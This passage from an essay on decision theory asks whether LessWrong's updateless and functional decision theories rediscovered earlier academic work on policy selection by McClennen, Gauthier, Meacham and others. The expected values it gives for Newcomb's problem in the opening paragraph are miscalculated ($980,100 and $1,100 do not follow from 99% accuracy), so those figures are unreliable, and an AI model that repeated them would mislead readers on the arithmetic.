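In Newcomb's problem, her choice depends less on how she scores gambles than on whether she treats the prediction as varying with her choice. If she does, and the prediction is right 99% of the time, she values taking one box at $980,100 and taking both at $1,100. If she instead holds the contents of the opaque box fixed, she takes both, because that adds $1,000 whatever the box contains.

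Sorted this way, McClennen and Dai overlap only on how later choices relate to earlier ones. *On The Independence Axiom* suggests that the two lines of work may eventually agree on how to evaluate gambles as well. It claims that LessWrong's research on updatelessness has been "converging on the same conclusion from a completely different direction", namely that the most stable agents may violate independence. If so, LessWrong reached that conclusion without borrowing it. But the claim would have to describe work that came after Dai's formula, because the formula respects independence and gives up separability instead.

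### How well does "rediscovery" fit?

There is a good case that policy selection was rediscovered. By 1944 game theorists treated the whole strategy as the object of choice, and by 1950 Wald was evaluating strategies by averaging over a prior. McClennen described an agent who carries out the best plan even against her later preferences, and Gauthier argued that she benefits from being such an agent. Woodford described a central bank that acts on a commitment it may never have made. In 2010 AlephNeil restated UDT as choosing the best strategy under the prior, and most of that theory was already in these older works. He had to add only that others might see the strategy before the agent carries it out, and Gauthier had covered much of that in his discussion of translucent people.

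The LessWrong debate also repeated old objections. Critics of FDT ask why an agent should burn to death for a policy that has already failed her, much as Parfit asked why a woman should let herself be blown up over a coconut. Gauthier had changed his theory in response to such difficulties, and his reasons would have been useful to anyone defending FDT, whether or not they accepted them.

However, no theory from before 2009 matches UDT in all four respects. Meacham's theory comes closest, but he and Dai were working at the same time, and he didn't fully endorse it. The older theories in which agents choose policies either leave out predictors or treat them as responding to a commitment the agent has already made. Hofstadter and Leslie linked the choices of separate agents, but neither gave a rule for choosing a policy over observations. "Rediscovery" therefore describes policy selection better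 than UDT as a whole.

Another defence is that the two groups were working on different problems. Schmied reports that many people have made this observation, and quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who attributes much of academics' lack of interest in LessWrong's decision theory to a disagreement about what the project is and what words like "right" mean. Roughly, philosophers ask which act is rational, while AI researchers ask which algorithm to build.

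That contrast fits Lewis well, since he could agree that one-boxers get rich and still call them irrational. It fits the most relevant precedents less well. Gauthier asked which way of deliberating would make an agent's life go best, Howard wrote a program that cooperates with its copies, and Danielson built artificial players to test Gauthier's ideas. All three asked something close to the designer's question, and Danielson's book came out 17 years before Dai's first post on UDT.
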